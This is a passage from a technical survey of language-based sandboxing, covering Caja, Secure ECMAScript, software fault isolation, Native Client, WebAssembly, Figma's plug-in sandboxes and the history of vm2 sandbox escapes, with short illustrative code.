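Reviewers who examined Caja's code in 2008 had trouble telling whether it was correct. Politz and colleagues quote their finding that Caja was "hard to review" because "no map states invariants and points to where they are enforced". The reviewers also asked for documentation of the trusted base. Four of the five people who wrote Caja's specification also co-wrote this "external" review.

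Politz and colleagues wrote that, to work on Caja, their type checker would have to analyze string patterns, because Caja built the names of its permission flags by joining strings. It would also have to account for tests that Caja had placed in separate functions. In ADsafe, they had copied one such test into 48 methods by hand, but they thought this would be infeasible for a library as large as Caja's.

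Caja was also slow, though it is hard to say by how much. Van Acker and Sabelfeld's 2016 comparison of sandboxes lists "no data" for Caja's performance. Maffeis and colleagues mention a "hefty performance cost" for programs that went through Valija. Cajita avoided that overhead, but without `this`, its objects could not share methods through a prototype, so creating an object with ten methods meant creating ten functions. Awad (2008), in *Cajita optimization strategy proposal*, called this Cajita's main performance issue.

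Another escape, disclosed in 2019, came from Caja's handling of HTML. If a guest's HTML contained an element that Caja did not permit, Caja gave it a harmless name, so `<title>` became `<caja-v-title>`. *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06* (Reid, 2019) explains that this was unsafe because browsers treat everything inside certain elements as plain text, even if it looks like markup. Caja had therefore not filtered the contents, but after the renaming the browser read them as markup. BrowserShield's developers had worried about the same kind of mismatch between two parsers.

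Google archived Caja on 31 January 2021 and stopped fixing its security flaws. In its notice, Google said that Caja had not kept up with research on web security, and that Google's own engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities as a result. Google directed users of Caja's HTML and CSS filters to another of its toolkits, but named no replacement for running other people's JavaScript inside a page.

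### What strict mode removed

By then, Caja's developers had long been trying to change JavaScript itself. Most of the translator's work made up for features of the language that broke the object-capability rule. If the language changed, a host could run guests' code almost as written. Miller took part in the committee that maintains the language standard, and *Google Caja* credits his advocacy for the introduction of `Object.freeze` in the fifth edition, of December 2009. That edition also introduced strict mode, which a program selects by placing `"use strict"` at the top of a script or function.

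Taly and colleagues group the relevant changes by the property that each one restores:

| Strict mode removes | What this restores |
| --- | --- |
| Deletion of variables, the `with` statement, and scope objects that inherit from prototypes | A reader can tell from the source which variable a name refers to |
| The rule that `this` becomes the window in a plain function call, and the built-in methods that could return the window | Code gets the window only if somebody provides it |
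| `caller` and `arguments` on functions, and `caller` and `callee` on lists of arguments | A function cannot inspect the function that called it |
| The link between a function's parameters and its list of arguments | Code that receives the list cannot change the parameters |

The first row matters even for very simple host code. Consider:

```
Object.prototype[e] = 24;
var x = 42;
var f = function foo() { return x; };
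f();
```

Under the older standard, the result is 42 unless `e` is the string `"x"`, in which case it is 24. The scope object for `foo` inherited from `Object.prototype`, so a property there could hide the variable. FBJS guests had used scope objects to replace Facebook's checks. In strict mode, programs cannot observe or obtain such objects.

Strict mode leaves two problems, according to Taly and colleagues. Guests can still change the built-ins, and a string passed to `eval` can contain code that nobody has examined. Secure ECMAScript, or SES, restricts strict mode further to deal with both. (ECMAScript is the official name of JavaScript.) SES-light, the version Taly and colleagues analysed, differs from SES mainly in leaving out getters and setters.

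In SES-light, a call to `eval` must list the outside variables that the string may use:

```
eval("var x = y + z", "y", "z");
```

Before running the string, `eval` checks which outside variables it mentions and rejects it if any are missing from the list. `x` need not be listed because the string declares it. An analysis tool such as ENCAP still cannot determine what the string will do, but it can assume that the string might do anything with `y` and `z` and ignore everything else.

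Since no browser had SES built in, it came as a script that the host ran first. According to Miller, the script repairs behaviour that departs from the standard, removes every built-in that is not on an allowlist, and sets up a substitute for the global object. It replaces `eval` and `Function` with versions that run code against this substitute, and it freezes the remaining built-ins. A guest that starts in this environment with no imports can compute, but it has no reference it can use to affect anything else.

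### An array method before and after freezing

The log shows why the built-ins have to be frozen. Suppose a host uses strict mode, gives a guest only `api.push`, and leaves the built-ins alone. The guest runs:

```
var stolen;
Array.prototype.push = function () { stolen = this; };
api.push("hello");
```

The host's own call to `log.push` runs the guest's replacement, which saves the log in `stolen`. Strict mode does nothing to prevent this.

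Now suppose the host first runs

```
Object.freeze(Array.prototype);
```

and then starts the same guest. In strict mode, the assignment to `Array.prototype.push` raises an error and the guest stops. In older code the assignment would do nothing, and `api.push("hello")` would simply add an entry to the log.

`Object.freeze` protects only an object's own properties. Even if `Array.prototype` is frozen, guests could still leave messages for each other in the properties of `Array.prototype.push`, because that function is also an object. SES therefore freezes everything that a program can reach from the built-ins. The host must also freeze `api`, or one guest could replace `api.push` and intercept what other guests try to log.

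Even with all this frozen, the faulty `store` method from the ADsafe case still leaks the array, because it writes to the log itself, which the host cannot freeze if it still needs to add entries. Miller mentions a second attack on the same method, by Jorge Chamorro, that replaces the array's prototype instead of its `push` method. Converting the position to a number stops this attack too.

Miller separates two problems here. SES solves the "offensive code problem", in which a guest abuses global powers or poisons shared objects. It only makes the "defensive code problem" solvable: the host's programmers still have to write objects that withstand hostile callers. Miller's example is a service that sends each message to a list of subscribers:

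```
publish: function (message) {
  for (var i = 0; i < subscribers.length; i++) {
    subscribers[i](message);
  }
}
```

A guest that subscribes can disrupt the publishing loop in three ways. The loop calls each subscriber as a method of the array, so `this` gives the guest the subscriber list, and it can remove everyone else. It can raise an error, which ends the loop before later subscribers get the message. Or it can publish another message from inside its own function, so that some subscribers receive the two in the wrong order. Miller solves these problems by scheduling each subscriber's call separately, to run after the loop finishes, without passing the array as `this`.

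### Hardened JavaScript and LavaMoat

SES continued outside Google under the name Hardened JavaScript. *Google Caja* reports that Agoric, a company that runs smart contracts on a blockchain, funds the work. A host uses it roughly like this:

```
lockdown();
const guest = new Compartment({ api: harden(api) });
guest.evaluate(source);
```

Like the earlier set-up script, `lockdown` removes built-in properties that are not on its allowlist and freezes the rest. `harden` freezes an object and everything reachable through its properties. Each compartment has its own global object, which contains the standard built-ins and whatever the host adds, here only `api`. It also has its own `eval` and `Function`, which run code inside the same compartment. Compartments share the frozen built-ins, so they take few resources to create, and a host and guest can pass objects to each other directly.

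Hardened JavaScript is stricter than Caja about time and randomness. Code in a compartment cannot read the clock or call `Math.random` unless the host provides them. But a guest runs on the same thread as its host and can stop the whole program with an endless loop. Compartments also do not limit what a guest does with the references it receives, so a guest with `api.push` can fill the log with false entries.

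The best-known application outside smart contracts is LavaMoat, a set of tools from the developers of the MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet. A typical JavaScript program includes hundreds of packages written by other people, and one compromised package can steal anything the program can access. LavaMoat puts each package in its own compartment. A policy file lists the global variables, system modules and other packages that each one may use, so a date-formatting package has no network access. LavaMoat can generate this file by analysing the packages. But if a package is already malicious when the file is generated, the policy will grant the access that the malicious code needs, and somebody reviewing the file has to notice the entry.

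Only part of this has become standard JavaScript. Strict mode and `Object.freeze` are in every browser. Compartments were still at stage 1 of the standards committee's process in 2025, meaning the committee had agreed to explore the idea but not to adopt it. Most hosts therefore load `lockdown` and `Compartment` as a library, although XS, a JavaScript engine for small devices, has them built in.

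### Faults in the engine and new syntax

A library of this kind depends on the JavaScript engine to enforce freezing. Mozilla (2015) disclosed that in Firefox, code could make some objects extensible again after Caja or SES had closed them to new properties. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 36. Caja's own flags would have avoided this problem because they did not rely on the browser to freeze anything.

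New syntax has caused more serious trouble. Miller and colleagues warned in 2008 that browser makers and standards committees could add dangerous features at any time. `lockdown` handles new properties of built-ins well because it removes any that are not on its allowlist. But the allowlist cannot block a new kind of expression, which code can use without holding a reference to anything.

By 2017, browsers had added the `import` expression, which loads code, and asynchronous functions, whose constructor turns a string into a program much as `Function` does. SES was not designed to handle either feature. Reid (2017), in *Caja Security Advisory 2017-11-14*, called the result "a complete breach of the Caja sandbox". The developers responded by parsing and rewriting all guest code again, so that only syntax they understood could get through. Error messages then no longer pointed to the right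 place in the source.

The newer SES library searches the source for text that looks like an `import` expression, which avoids the size and overhead of a full parser. In August 2023 its maintainers disclosed that the search missed one way of writing the expression, which gave guests access to the host's `import`. They corrected the search pattern. As with ADsafe's filter, the whole system's safety depended on a text check interpreting the source the same way the browser does.

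### Programs that break when built-ins are frozen

Many existing programs change the built-ins on purpose. In *Monkey patching safely with Valija*, Miller (2008) describes a visit from Tobie Langel, a developer of the Prototype library, who explained that Prototype was hard to run under Caja mainly because it adds its own methods to the objects that all programs share. Finifter and colleagues found that such additions let guests escape from ADsafe, so a host can hardly allow guests to make them. Host code can still add methods before it calls `lockdown`, but it must then make sure that they are safe for guests to use.

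Freezing also breaks programs that never touch a built-in. The following code gives a single object its own `toString` method:

```
var point = {};
point.toString = function () { return "(3, 5)"; };
```

Freezing `Object.prototype` makes its `toString` read-only, and JavaScript does not let an assignment create a property on an object that inherits a read-only one with the same name. The second line therefore fails even though `point` itself is not frozen. In strict mode it raises an error, and in older code it silently does nothing. Programmers call this rule the override mistake. To work around it, `lockdown` replaces the properties that programs most often override with pairs of functions that imitate normal assignment. This lets many libraries work, but it covers only the names the maintainers have thought of, and it makes objects harder to inspect in a debugger.

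A host can avoid these conflicts by giving the guest a separate set of built-ins or a separate JavaScript engine. Figma, which makes a design tool, switched to a separate engine for plug-ins in 2019 after researchers found vulnerabilities in the sandbox it had been using.

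## Software fault isolation and WebAssembly

JavaScript is hard to contain largely because it offers many ways to reach an object, while machine code has far fewer dangerous operations. A compiled program can affect the rest of its process only by writing to memory, jumping to code outside the program or calling the operating system, and it can learn secrets only by reading memory or measuring time. Software fault isolation rewrites a guest's machine code so that these operations stay within limits set by the host.

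Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues developed software fault isolation in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993) for programs that load other people's extensions. The POSTGRES database, for example, let users add data types such as polygons as compiled C code, and a bug in that code could corrupt the database. Running the extension in a separate process would prevent this, but a round trip between two processes on a DECstation of the time took about 205 microseconds, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary function call. With software fault isolation, the program and its extension share a process, and a call between them took 1.1 microseconds.

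### Two instructions before each write

The host gives the guest a block of memory in which all addresses begin with the same digits. Suppose the block runs from 0x20000000 to 0x20FFFFFF, in hexadecimal notation, so that every address in it begins with 20. The host keeps its log elsewhere, at 0x7A3141C8, and the guest tries to write there. The rewriter has put two instructions before the write:

```
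d = a AND 0x00FFFFFF     // 0x7A3141C8 becomes 0x003141C8
d = d OR  0x20000000     // 0x003141C8 becomes 0x203141C8
write x to address d
```

The first instruction clears the two leading digits and the second sets them to 20. The write therefore changes the guest's own memory, not the log. An address that already begins with 20 stays the same, so correct programs behave as before. A faulty guest may damage its own data, because the mask redirects bad addresses without reporting them. Wahbe and colleagues also describe a version that compares the leading digits and stops the guest if they are wrong. This helps with debugging but takes four instructions instead of two.

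Some writes don't need their own mask. If the address is fixed, a tool can check it in advance. If the address is a short, fixed distance from a masked one, the host can rely on guard zones, which are stretches of unusable memory on either side of the block. The processor raises an error when code tries to write there.

The rewriter applies the same kind of mask to computed jumps, with a separate block for code. It replaces the guest's direct operating system calls with calls to trusted code that decides whether to allow each request. The guest can leave its block only through a table of approved exits, which it cannot modify.

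### Jumping past the mask

A masked jump can still land anywhere in the guest's code, including on the write instruction itself, skipping the two instructions inserted before it. If the write took its address from `a`, the guest could put the log's address in `a`, jump straight to the write and bypass the mask.

For this reason the write uses `d`, a register that Wahbe and colleagues reserve for inserted code. The host puts a valid address in `d` before the guest starts, and the guest's own instructions never change `d`. A guest that jumps to the write can only write to the last masked address. If it jumps to the second instruction, the OR, the address in `d` stays the same because it already begins with 20. The reserved register serves the same purpose as the dollar-named variables that Maffeis and colleagues reserved for their JavaScript checks.

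This argument assumes that the processor always reads the code as the same sequence of instructions. That holds for the simple processors Wahbe and colleagues used, but not for the x86 processors in most personal computers, whose instructions vary in length. The five bytes

```
B8 CD 80 00 00
```

load a harmless number into a register. If a jump lands on the second byte, the processor reads `CD 80`, which on Linux is a call to the operating system. A tool that reads the code only from the beginning would miss this instruction. Greg Morrisett told The Register (2011) that checking every possible reading was infeasible. The remedy, which McCamant and Morrisett, in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*, worked out for x86, was to pad the code so that instructions line up with fixed boundaries, and to let computed jumps land only on those boundaries.

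### Native Client and its verifier

Google built on this work in Native Client, which ran compiled programs inside web pages. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) describes a modified compiler that produces code in the required form. The browser does not trust this compiler, so before running a program it passes the machine code to a small verifier, which accepts or rejects it. Similarly, in ADsafe the guest's author wrote the checks and JSLint confirmed that none were missing.

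The verifier requires that no instruction cross a 32-byte boundary and that every computed jump consist of this pair:

```
and  eax, 0xffffffe0
jmp  eax
```

The first instruction rounds the destination down to a multiple of 32, so 0x00011237 becomes 0x00011220. The two instructions must fit within one 32-byte block, and no other jump may go directly to the second one.

Yee and colleagues prove that a program that passes these checks can never execute an instruction the verifier has not examined. Execution can continue from an examined instruction in three ways:

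1. It goes on to the next instruction, which the verifier has also examined.
2. It follows a jump to a fixed address, which the verifier has checked.
3. It follows a computed jump to the start of a 32-byte block. Since no instruction crosses a boundary, an examined instruction begins there.

Once the verifier can read the code reliably, it only has to look for forbidden instructions. These include operating-system calls and the ordinary x86 return instruction, which takes its destination from memory. If a program checked that destination first, another of its threads could change it between the check and the return. FBJS had the same problem with property names that changed between check and use. Native Client avoids this by loading the destination into a register, masking it there and jumping to it.

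Native Client used x86 segments, a hardware feature, to confine the guest's reads and writes to a 256-megabyte region without inserting any instructions. The verifier, including its instruction decoder, had fewer than 600 C statements, and anyone could write another compiler without adding to the trusted computing base.

The verifier was small but still had faults. Yee and colleagues report that early tests with random programs exposed critical defects, and according to The Register, a public contest in 2009 exposed further bugs in the system. Some processors also froze on unusual combinations of instruction prefixes, so the team permitted only combinations known to be useful.

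### Proving one instruction at a time

A later system, Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), makes verification simpler still. It runs on ARM processors and gives each guest a 4-gigabyte block. Its verifier accepts any sequence of instructions from an allowlist. In *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) could therefore prove it safe by examining each permitted instruction separately.

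The proof starts with conditions that the registers must meet while a guest runs. For example, one register always holds the start of the block, and the register for memory addresses always points into the block or into the guard zones the host has left just outside it. A computer then proved for each permitted instruction that if these conditions hold beforehand, no access outside the block succeeds, and that afterwards the conditions still hold or the guest has stopped. By induction, any sequence of permitted instructions is safe.

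An ARM instruction has 32 bits, so there are about 4.3 billion possible encodings. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran all of them through the verifier and checked every one it accepted, which took about 20 hours on a machine with 160 processor cores. They found mistakes in LFI's written specification but none in the verifier. Earlier versions had errors because they permitted some instructions that changed registers in ways the designers had not expected.

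Maffeis and colleagues used the same kind of induction for JavaScript, but they had to go through the language's constructs by hand. In JavaScript, an expression such as `a + b` may call a function that the attacker wrote, whereas an ARM addition changes one register and perhaps a few status bits. ARM code also has no prototypes or shared built-in methods, so the proof does not need to consider what earlier guest code may have done to them.

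The proof covers the verifier but not LFI's runtime, the trusted code that handles a guest's requests to draw on the screen or use the network. The proof also depends on a formal description of the processor, much as the JavaScript proofs depend on the language standard.

### WebAssembly's memory and imports

Native Client worked only in Chrome, and a program compiled for one type of processor would not run on another. Engineers from Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple designed WebAssembly as a common replacement. *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Haas, Rossberg and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a compact code format that compilers for languages such as C can produce and each browser translates into machine code.

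A WebAssembly guest has its own memory, a large array of bytes numbered from zero. Its loads and stores can only reach this array, and an access past the end stops the guest with an error called a trap. The guest's code, its record of active function calls and the browser's data are outside the array, so a bug in the guest can corrupt its data but can't make a function return to an arbitrary address. WebAssembly also has no jumps to arbitrary positions in the code. A branch can only leave or restart a block that encloses it, and a call through a table first checks that the entry exists and has the expected type.

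To do anything outside its own memory, a guest needs imports, which are functions, memories and other items that the host supplies when it starts the guest. Suppose that a host written in JavaScript supplies one function for the log:

```
function push(start, length) {
  var bytes = new Uint8Array(memory.buffer, start, length);
  log.push(decode(bytes));
}
```

The guest puts the text of an entry in its own memory and calls `push` with two numbers that give the text's location. It cannot pass an object with a hostile `toString` method, because only numbers cross the boundary in the 2017 design. It also cannot replace `Array.prototype.push`, because it has no reference to any JavaScript object. Even the faulty `store` method from the ADsafe case would be safe here, because the position would always arrive as a number.

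Haas and colleagues proved that a program that passes WebAssembly's type checks either runs forever, traps or finishes with results of the right types, and that it cannot corrupt memory outside its array. The proof assumes that the browser implements the language correctly. A WebAssembly engine checks the portable format before compiling it, so the compiler is part of the trusted base. Native Client kept the compiler out of the trusted base by verifying the finished machine code. Sotoudeh and Yedidia cite WebAssembly's reliance on a trusted compiler as a reason to prefer their own approach.

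WebAssembly engines often need no extra instructions to check memory accesses. A guest's address and the fixed offset that an instruction may add to it each have 32 bits, so their sum is always below 8 gigabytes. On a 64-bit machine, the engine can reserve that much address space and make everything beyond the guest's actual memory inaccessible, so that the processor catches any access past the end. Wasmtime, an engine used outside browsers, also places a 2-gigabyte guard region before the guest's memory in case a compiler bug causes a large address to be treated as negative, according to its *Security* documentation.

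### Measured overheads

| System | Test programs | Cost compared with ordinary machine code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wahbe and colleagues, masking writes and jumps | SPEC92 and other C programs | 4.3 percent on average |
| Wahbe and colleagues, masking reads as well | The same | 17.6 percent on an Alpha, 21.8 percent on a DECstation |
| Native Client | SPEC2000 | About 5 percent on average, 13 percent at worst |
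| WebAssembly, 2017 | PolyBenchC | Seven programs within 10 percent, nearly all within twice the time |
| WebAssembly, 2019 | SPEC CPU | 45 percent slower on average in Firefox, 55 percent in Chrome |

A guest whose reads are unrestricted can read the log and every other secret in the process, so the 4.3 percent figure applies to containing damage, not to protecting secrets. Native Client also restricted reads, with little slowdown, because the hardware enforced the restriction. Most of Native Client's slowdown came from padding, which made one program 57.5 percent larger.

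The two WebAssembly results differ largely because they come from different test programs. *Not So Fast* (Jangda, Powers and colleagues, 2019) points out that the earlier tests used scientific routines of about 100 lines each. With larger applications, the worst slowdowns were 2.08 times in Firefox and 2.5 times in Chrome. Some of the slowdowns came from missing optimizations that browsers could add later, and others came from WebAssembly's design. All were far smaller than the hundredfold slowdowns that BrowserShield imposed on some JavaScript operations.

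When a guest calls its host often, the time each call takes matters more than these averages. Wahbe and colleagues tested four database queries that used polygon extensions. Software fault isolation added 1.7 to 5.7 percent to the queries' running time, and the team estimated that separate processes would have added 18.6 to 38.6 percent.

### Imported functions and returned values

The WebAssembly standard does not define what an import may do. W3C's *WebAssembly JavaScript Interface* explains that the core specification leaves all contact with the outside to the host, the program that runs the guest. WASI, a standard set of imports for files and other system services, follows the object-capability approach. According to WASI's *Security*, a guest starts with no outside access and gets only what the host explicitly grants.

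The imports a host grants are a mediating library, like the one in ADsafe, and the proofs about memory do not cover them. If a host imports a general function that calls any JavaScript method by name, the guest can do whatever those methods allow. A more restricted import can also do unexpected harm, and Wasmtime's documentation gives the example of printing text. Some terminals treat certain character sequences as commands that write files or run programs, so Wasmtime makes these sequences harmless when output goes to a terminal. An administrator who displays the log in a terminal would need the same protection, even though the guest has only appended entries.

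Data that the guest returns can be just as dangerous. Firefox uses a framework called RLBox to contain libraries, including those that parse fonts and XML. These libraries come from outside projects and may contain bugs that let a malicious web page take control of them. RLBox compiles each library to WebAssembly and marks the data it returns as tainted (Bars, Schloegel and colleagues, 2025, *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*).

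Suppose that Firefox asks a font library how many characters a font contains and uses the answer as the number of items to copy into an array. If an attacker controls the library, it may return a number larger than the array. Firefox would then overwrite its own memory, outside the sandbox, although the library itself had written nothing there. In outline, with invented names, RLBox requires something like this:

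```
tainted<int> t = count_characters(font);
int n = check(t, 0, MAX_CHARACTERS);
```

The compiler rejects code that uses `t` where the program needs an ordinary number, so the programmer cannot omit the check by accident. But the compiler cannot verify that the limits in the check are right.

Bars and colleagues tested a similar boundary in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. V8 keeps most of the objects that scripts can use in a separate region, on the assumption that attackers will sometimes gain control of it. The trusted part of the engine must therefore treat everything it reads there as hostile. The researchers' tool altered this data as the engine read it and watched for memory errors in the trusted part. They found 19 security bugs. In some, the engine read a value twice, so an attacker could change it after the check.

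### Figma's two sandboxes

Figma's plug-ins are JavaScript programs that edit a user's designs. *How to build a plugin system on the web* describes how Figma first tried putting them in iframes. Each plug-in needed a copy of the document, and preparing that copy took 14 seconds for one large file from Microsoft. Figma then decided to run plug-ins alongside its own code and considered two ways to do it.

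Figma considered two ways to run plug-ins. One was to compile Duktape, a small JavaScript interpreter, to WebAssembly and run plug-ins inside it. The other was the Realms shim, from the company behind Hardened JavaScript. The shim ran plug-ins in the browser's own JavaScript engine, with their own copy of the built-ins, and used an allowlist to control which global variables they could name. Figma chose the shim because plug-ins ran at full speed and developers could use the browser's debugger.

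When a plug-in shares the host's JavaScript engine, it can inspect every function the host provides, because each function is an object. In Figma's example, a host wraps `console.log` in a new function and passes that to a plug-in. The wrapper hides `console`, but it inherits from the host's built-ins, through which the plug-in can escape the sandbox. To be safe, the wrapper has to be created inside the sandbox.

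Rather than expect its programmers to remember this for every new feature, Figma wrote about 500 lines of code through which all values had to pass. The rest of its plug-in interface could copy numbers and strings in and out, but it could refer to a plug-in's objects only by opaque handles. Setting a shape's opacity, for instance, looks roughly like this:

```
set: function (shape, value) {
  getNode(vm, shape).opacity = vm.getNumber(value);
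}
```

Here `shape` and `value` are handles, and `getNumber` returns a plain number. The same interface would work with an interpreter, so Figma could change sandboxes without rewriting its features or breaking plug-ins.

A vulnerability in the shim became public on 14 September 2019, and private reports of others followed. Figma's *An update on plugin security* (2019) says that the vulnerabilities involved the shim confusing objects from inside the sandbox with objects from outside. The shim's developers fixed the flaws, and Figma found no evidence that any plug-in had exploited them, but on 25 September it switched to QuickJS, an interpreter compiled to WebAssembly.

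QuickJS stores its objects as bytes in the guest's memory, so the browser's engine cannot treat them as its own objects. QuickJS is a C program and may have memory bugs, but a plug-in that exploited one could still reach only the interpreter's memory and its imports. The imported functions would then have to be safe for any argument, including handles that the plug-in had never received. In return for this isolation, Figma accepted that some plug-ins would run somewhat slower. Plug-ins that need a user interface or network access run the code for it in an iframe, so Figma did not have to build safe versions of the browser's page functions.

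### Spectre and the limits of address checks

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a class of attacks that can reveal memory a program has no permission to read. To save time, a processor predicts which way a branch will go and executes the instructions that follow. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards their results, but data it fetched may remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. When the branch is a bounds check, the processor may briefly read a secret from outside the guest's memory and load data into the cache from an address that depends on that secret. The guest can then infer the secret by timing later reads.

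The check is correct, and no instruction returns the forbidden value to the guest. The proofs for LFI and WebAssembly therefore still hold, but they do not cover timing. A processor has less to guess with masks than with branches, because masks are arithmetic. But it also guesses where computed jumps will go, and may briefly execute code at a destination that the mask would have ruled out.

Narayan and colleagues, who also developed RLBox, showed that Spectre can bypass WebAssembly's isolation, according to *Comparing Security and Efficiency of WebAssembly and Linux Containers* (2024). Their system, Swivel, prevents this by changing the compiled code, which makes it somewhat slower. Wasmtime has more limited defences, described as basic in its documentation. It protects the checks on function tables and on branches that choose among several destinations. It also protects memory bounds checks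 if the host configures the engine to use them, but by default it relies on inaccessible memory instead.

A host can also withhold the clock, since a WebAssembly guest can read the time only through an import. This makes a timing attack harder, but a guest with several threads can measure time by running a counter in one of them, and an accomplice outside can time the host's responses.

The more thorough defence is to keep secrets out of the guest's process, as browsers now do by running different sites in separate processes. To protect the log this way, the host would have to store it in another process and have `push` send each entry there as a message. Each call would then incur the switching overhead that software fault isolation was meant to avoid.

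## vm2 and proxies between host and guest

Figma allowed only numbers, strings and handles to pass between its own code and a plug-in. vm2, a library for Node.js that Patrik Simek started in about 2014, instead lets the host and guest use each other's live objects. It runs both in the same process and JavaScript engine. According to CNews' *В библиотеке vm2 снова нашли лазейку для выхода из «песочницы»* (2026), more than 200,000 projects on GitHub have used it, including online compilers, chatbots and services that run their customers' scripts.

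Node's built-in `vm` module gives a guest its own global object and built-ins, so a guest that replaces `Array.prototype.push` does not affect the host's arrays. But cmdresearch's *JS Sandbox Fundamentals* explains that an object passed between host and guest keeps its original prototype. A guest that receives a host object can therefore reach the host's built-ins, including `Function`, which can create code that runs outside the guest's environment. vm2 adds a layer of proxies to prevent this.

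### Proxies and membranes

A proxy is an object that stands in for another one. The programmer can supply a function, called a trap, for each kind of operation, such as reading a property, writing one or calling a function. The trap runs instead of the normal operation. JavaScript has had proxies since 2015, with thirteen kinds of trap.

One proxy around a host object would not protect much, because reading a property could return another host object with no proxy around it. A membrane is a system of proxies that also wraps whatever each operation returns. In outline, it works like this:

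```
function toGuest(value) {
  if (isPrimitive(value)) { return value; }
  if (known.has(value)) { return known.get(value); }
  var proxy = new Proxy(standIn(value), {
    get: function (target, name) {
      return toGuest(value[name]);
    },
    apply: function (target, self, args) {
      try {
        return toGuest(call(value, toHost(self), args.map(toHost)));
      } catch (e) { throw toGuest(e); }
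    }
    // and eleven more traps
  });
  known.set(value, proxy);
  return proxy;
}
```

Strings, numbers and other primitive values pass through unchanged, since they contain no references. `toHost` does the same in the other direction. The table `known` ensures that an object always gets the same proxy, so comparisons still work. It also maps a proxy back to the original object when the proxy is passed to the side the object came from.

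The proxy's target is a stand-in for the real object because JavaScript limits what a trap may return. If a property of the target is permanently fixed, the `get` trap must return that property's exact value. A membrane that used a frozen object as its target would therefore get an error whenever it tried to return a wrapped version of one of the object's properties.

vm2's membrane, as cmdresearch describes it, has some further precautions. It saves references to the built-in functions it depends on before the guest starts. It gives the proxy for a host array the guest's own `Array.prototype`, so that the guest's tests for arrays still succeed. If the guest asks for `Function` or one of its variants, it gets an empty object.

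### One call across the boundary

Suppose the host's `api.push` now saves each entry to disk. It accepts a function to call when the log is full, and it returns a promise, an object that delivers a result later. The guest runs:

```
var entry = { text: "Ten points" };
api.push(entry, onFull).then(done);
```

1. The guest reads `api.push`. The `get` trap fetches the host's function and returns a proxy for it.
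2. The guest calls that proxy. The `apply` trap replaces `this`, which is the proxy for `api`, with the real `api`. `entry` and `onFull` belong to the guest, so the host receives proxies for them.
3. The host reads `entry.text`. If the guest has defined `text` as a getter, guest code runs in the middle of the host's function.
4. If the log is full, the host calls `onFull`. Any objects it passes need proxies on the guest's side, and the result or error needs one on the way back.
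5. If `push` raises an error, that error is a host object, and the membrane must wrap it before the guest can catch it.
6. Otherwise the guest receives a proxy for the promise. When the save finishes, the result needs wrapping before `done` gets it. If the save fails, the reason for the failure needs wrapping too.

The third step endangers hosts even when the membrane works. The vm2 documentation warns that just logging an object returned by a guest can run guest code, outside any time limit the host has set. It advises hosts to discard every result that is not a primitive value.

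The membrane also doesn't fix a badly designed interface. The attack on the faulty `store` method from the ADsafe case would still work, because `this` would be a proxy for the log, and vm2's ordinary proxies allow reading and writing.

### Why vm2 also rewrites source

A proxy has no trap for exceptions. If the engine itself raises an error while running host code, a `catch` block in the guest could receive the raw host object. vm2 therefore parses the guest's source and adds a line at the start of every `catch` block:

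```
try { work(); } catch (e) {
  e = STATE.handleException(e);
  report(e);
}
```

`STATE` stands here for an internal object with a long reserved name, and `handleException` wraps the error if it came from the host. vm2 rewrites `with` statements so that they cannot hide this object behind a property of the same name, and it redirects `import` expressions to its own code. It applies the same rewriting to strings that the guest passes to `Function` or `eval`. The project's documentation lists some side effects, including that a function that prints its own source may show the rewritten version. BrowserShield was designed to avoid this.

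Promises need another measure because the engine passes their results directly to callbacks, without a `catch` block and sometimes without a proxy. vm2 replaces the promise methods `then` and `catch` with versions that wrap each value before passing it to the callback.

Guests could also bypass the rewriting, because vm2 saved time by skipping the parser if the source contained none of a few keywords. A guest that avoided those keywords could refer to the internal object by name. According to vm2's *Changelog*, version 3.11.0 made the test for skipping stricter. Guests could still reach the object through a computed property name on the global object, so version 3.11.2 moved the variable holding the object to a scope outside the global object, where a property lookup could not find it.

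### Discontinuation and revival

Before 2023, Simek's feature list for vm2 described the library as "immune to all known methods of attacks". The Hacker News lists one escape from 2022 and six from 2023. Several involved errors. Sophos' *Popular server side JavaScript security sandbox vm2 patches remote execution hole* explains that one of these used a flaw in a function meant to help guests clean up after errors in background tasks. The 2023 notes in vm2's *Releases* also mention fixes to the protection of `catch` blocks and to a proxy that leaked a host array.

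After another escape in July 2023, CVE-2023-37903, Simek discontinued the project. The notice on Yarn's *vm2* page said that the library "should not be used for production" and suggested moving to another library, isolated-vm. CNews reports that vm2 was still downloaded up to a million times a week during the year before January 2026.

In October 2025 Simek revived vm2 with version 3.10.0, which fixed all the flaws known at the time. Another critical escape, CVE-2026-22709, became public in January 2026. Version 3.10.1 fixed it partly and version 3.10.2 fixed it fully. In May, The Hacker News' *vm2 Node.js Library Vulnerabilities Enable Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) reported twelve more critical flaws. Versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.4 together closed 28 advisories, some of them about crashes or leaked data.

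Later in the year GitLab, which runs a software development platform, reported a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. GitLab says in *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* that it found the flaw with its own AI tools. Simek fixed it in version 3.11.7. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists newer flaws, including one in version 3.11.8 and another that affects all versions before 3.12.1.

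### Root causes of the escapes

Many escapes began when a host object reached the guest without a proxy. In CVE-2026-22709, vm2 had created its own type of promise and checked the values it delivered, but asynchronous functions always return the engine's original type, whose callbacks vm2 did not check properly. Before version 3.11.0, a related flaw described in OSV's *CVE-2026-44000* let the result of a host promise reach the guest without a proxy.

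OSV's *GHSA-ffh4-j6h5-pg66* (2026) describes another such path, a complete escape through WebAssembly that needed no cooperation from the host. WebAssembly code could catch JavaScript errors without a JavaScript `catch` block for vm2 to rewrite. vm2 now removes the feature that made this possible.

One defence in vm2's membrane code kept temporary records in an array that inherited from the guest's `Array.prototype`. A guest could define a setter on that prototype (a function that runs when a program assigns to a property) and receive the records as vm2 stored them. Version 3.11.2 fixed this by defining each entry directly on the array, which does not trigger inherited setters. The function that formats error reports contained the same mistake, though there was no known way to escape through it. Version 3.11.4 fixed that function.

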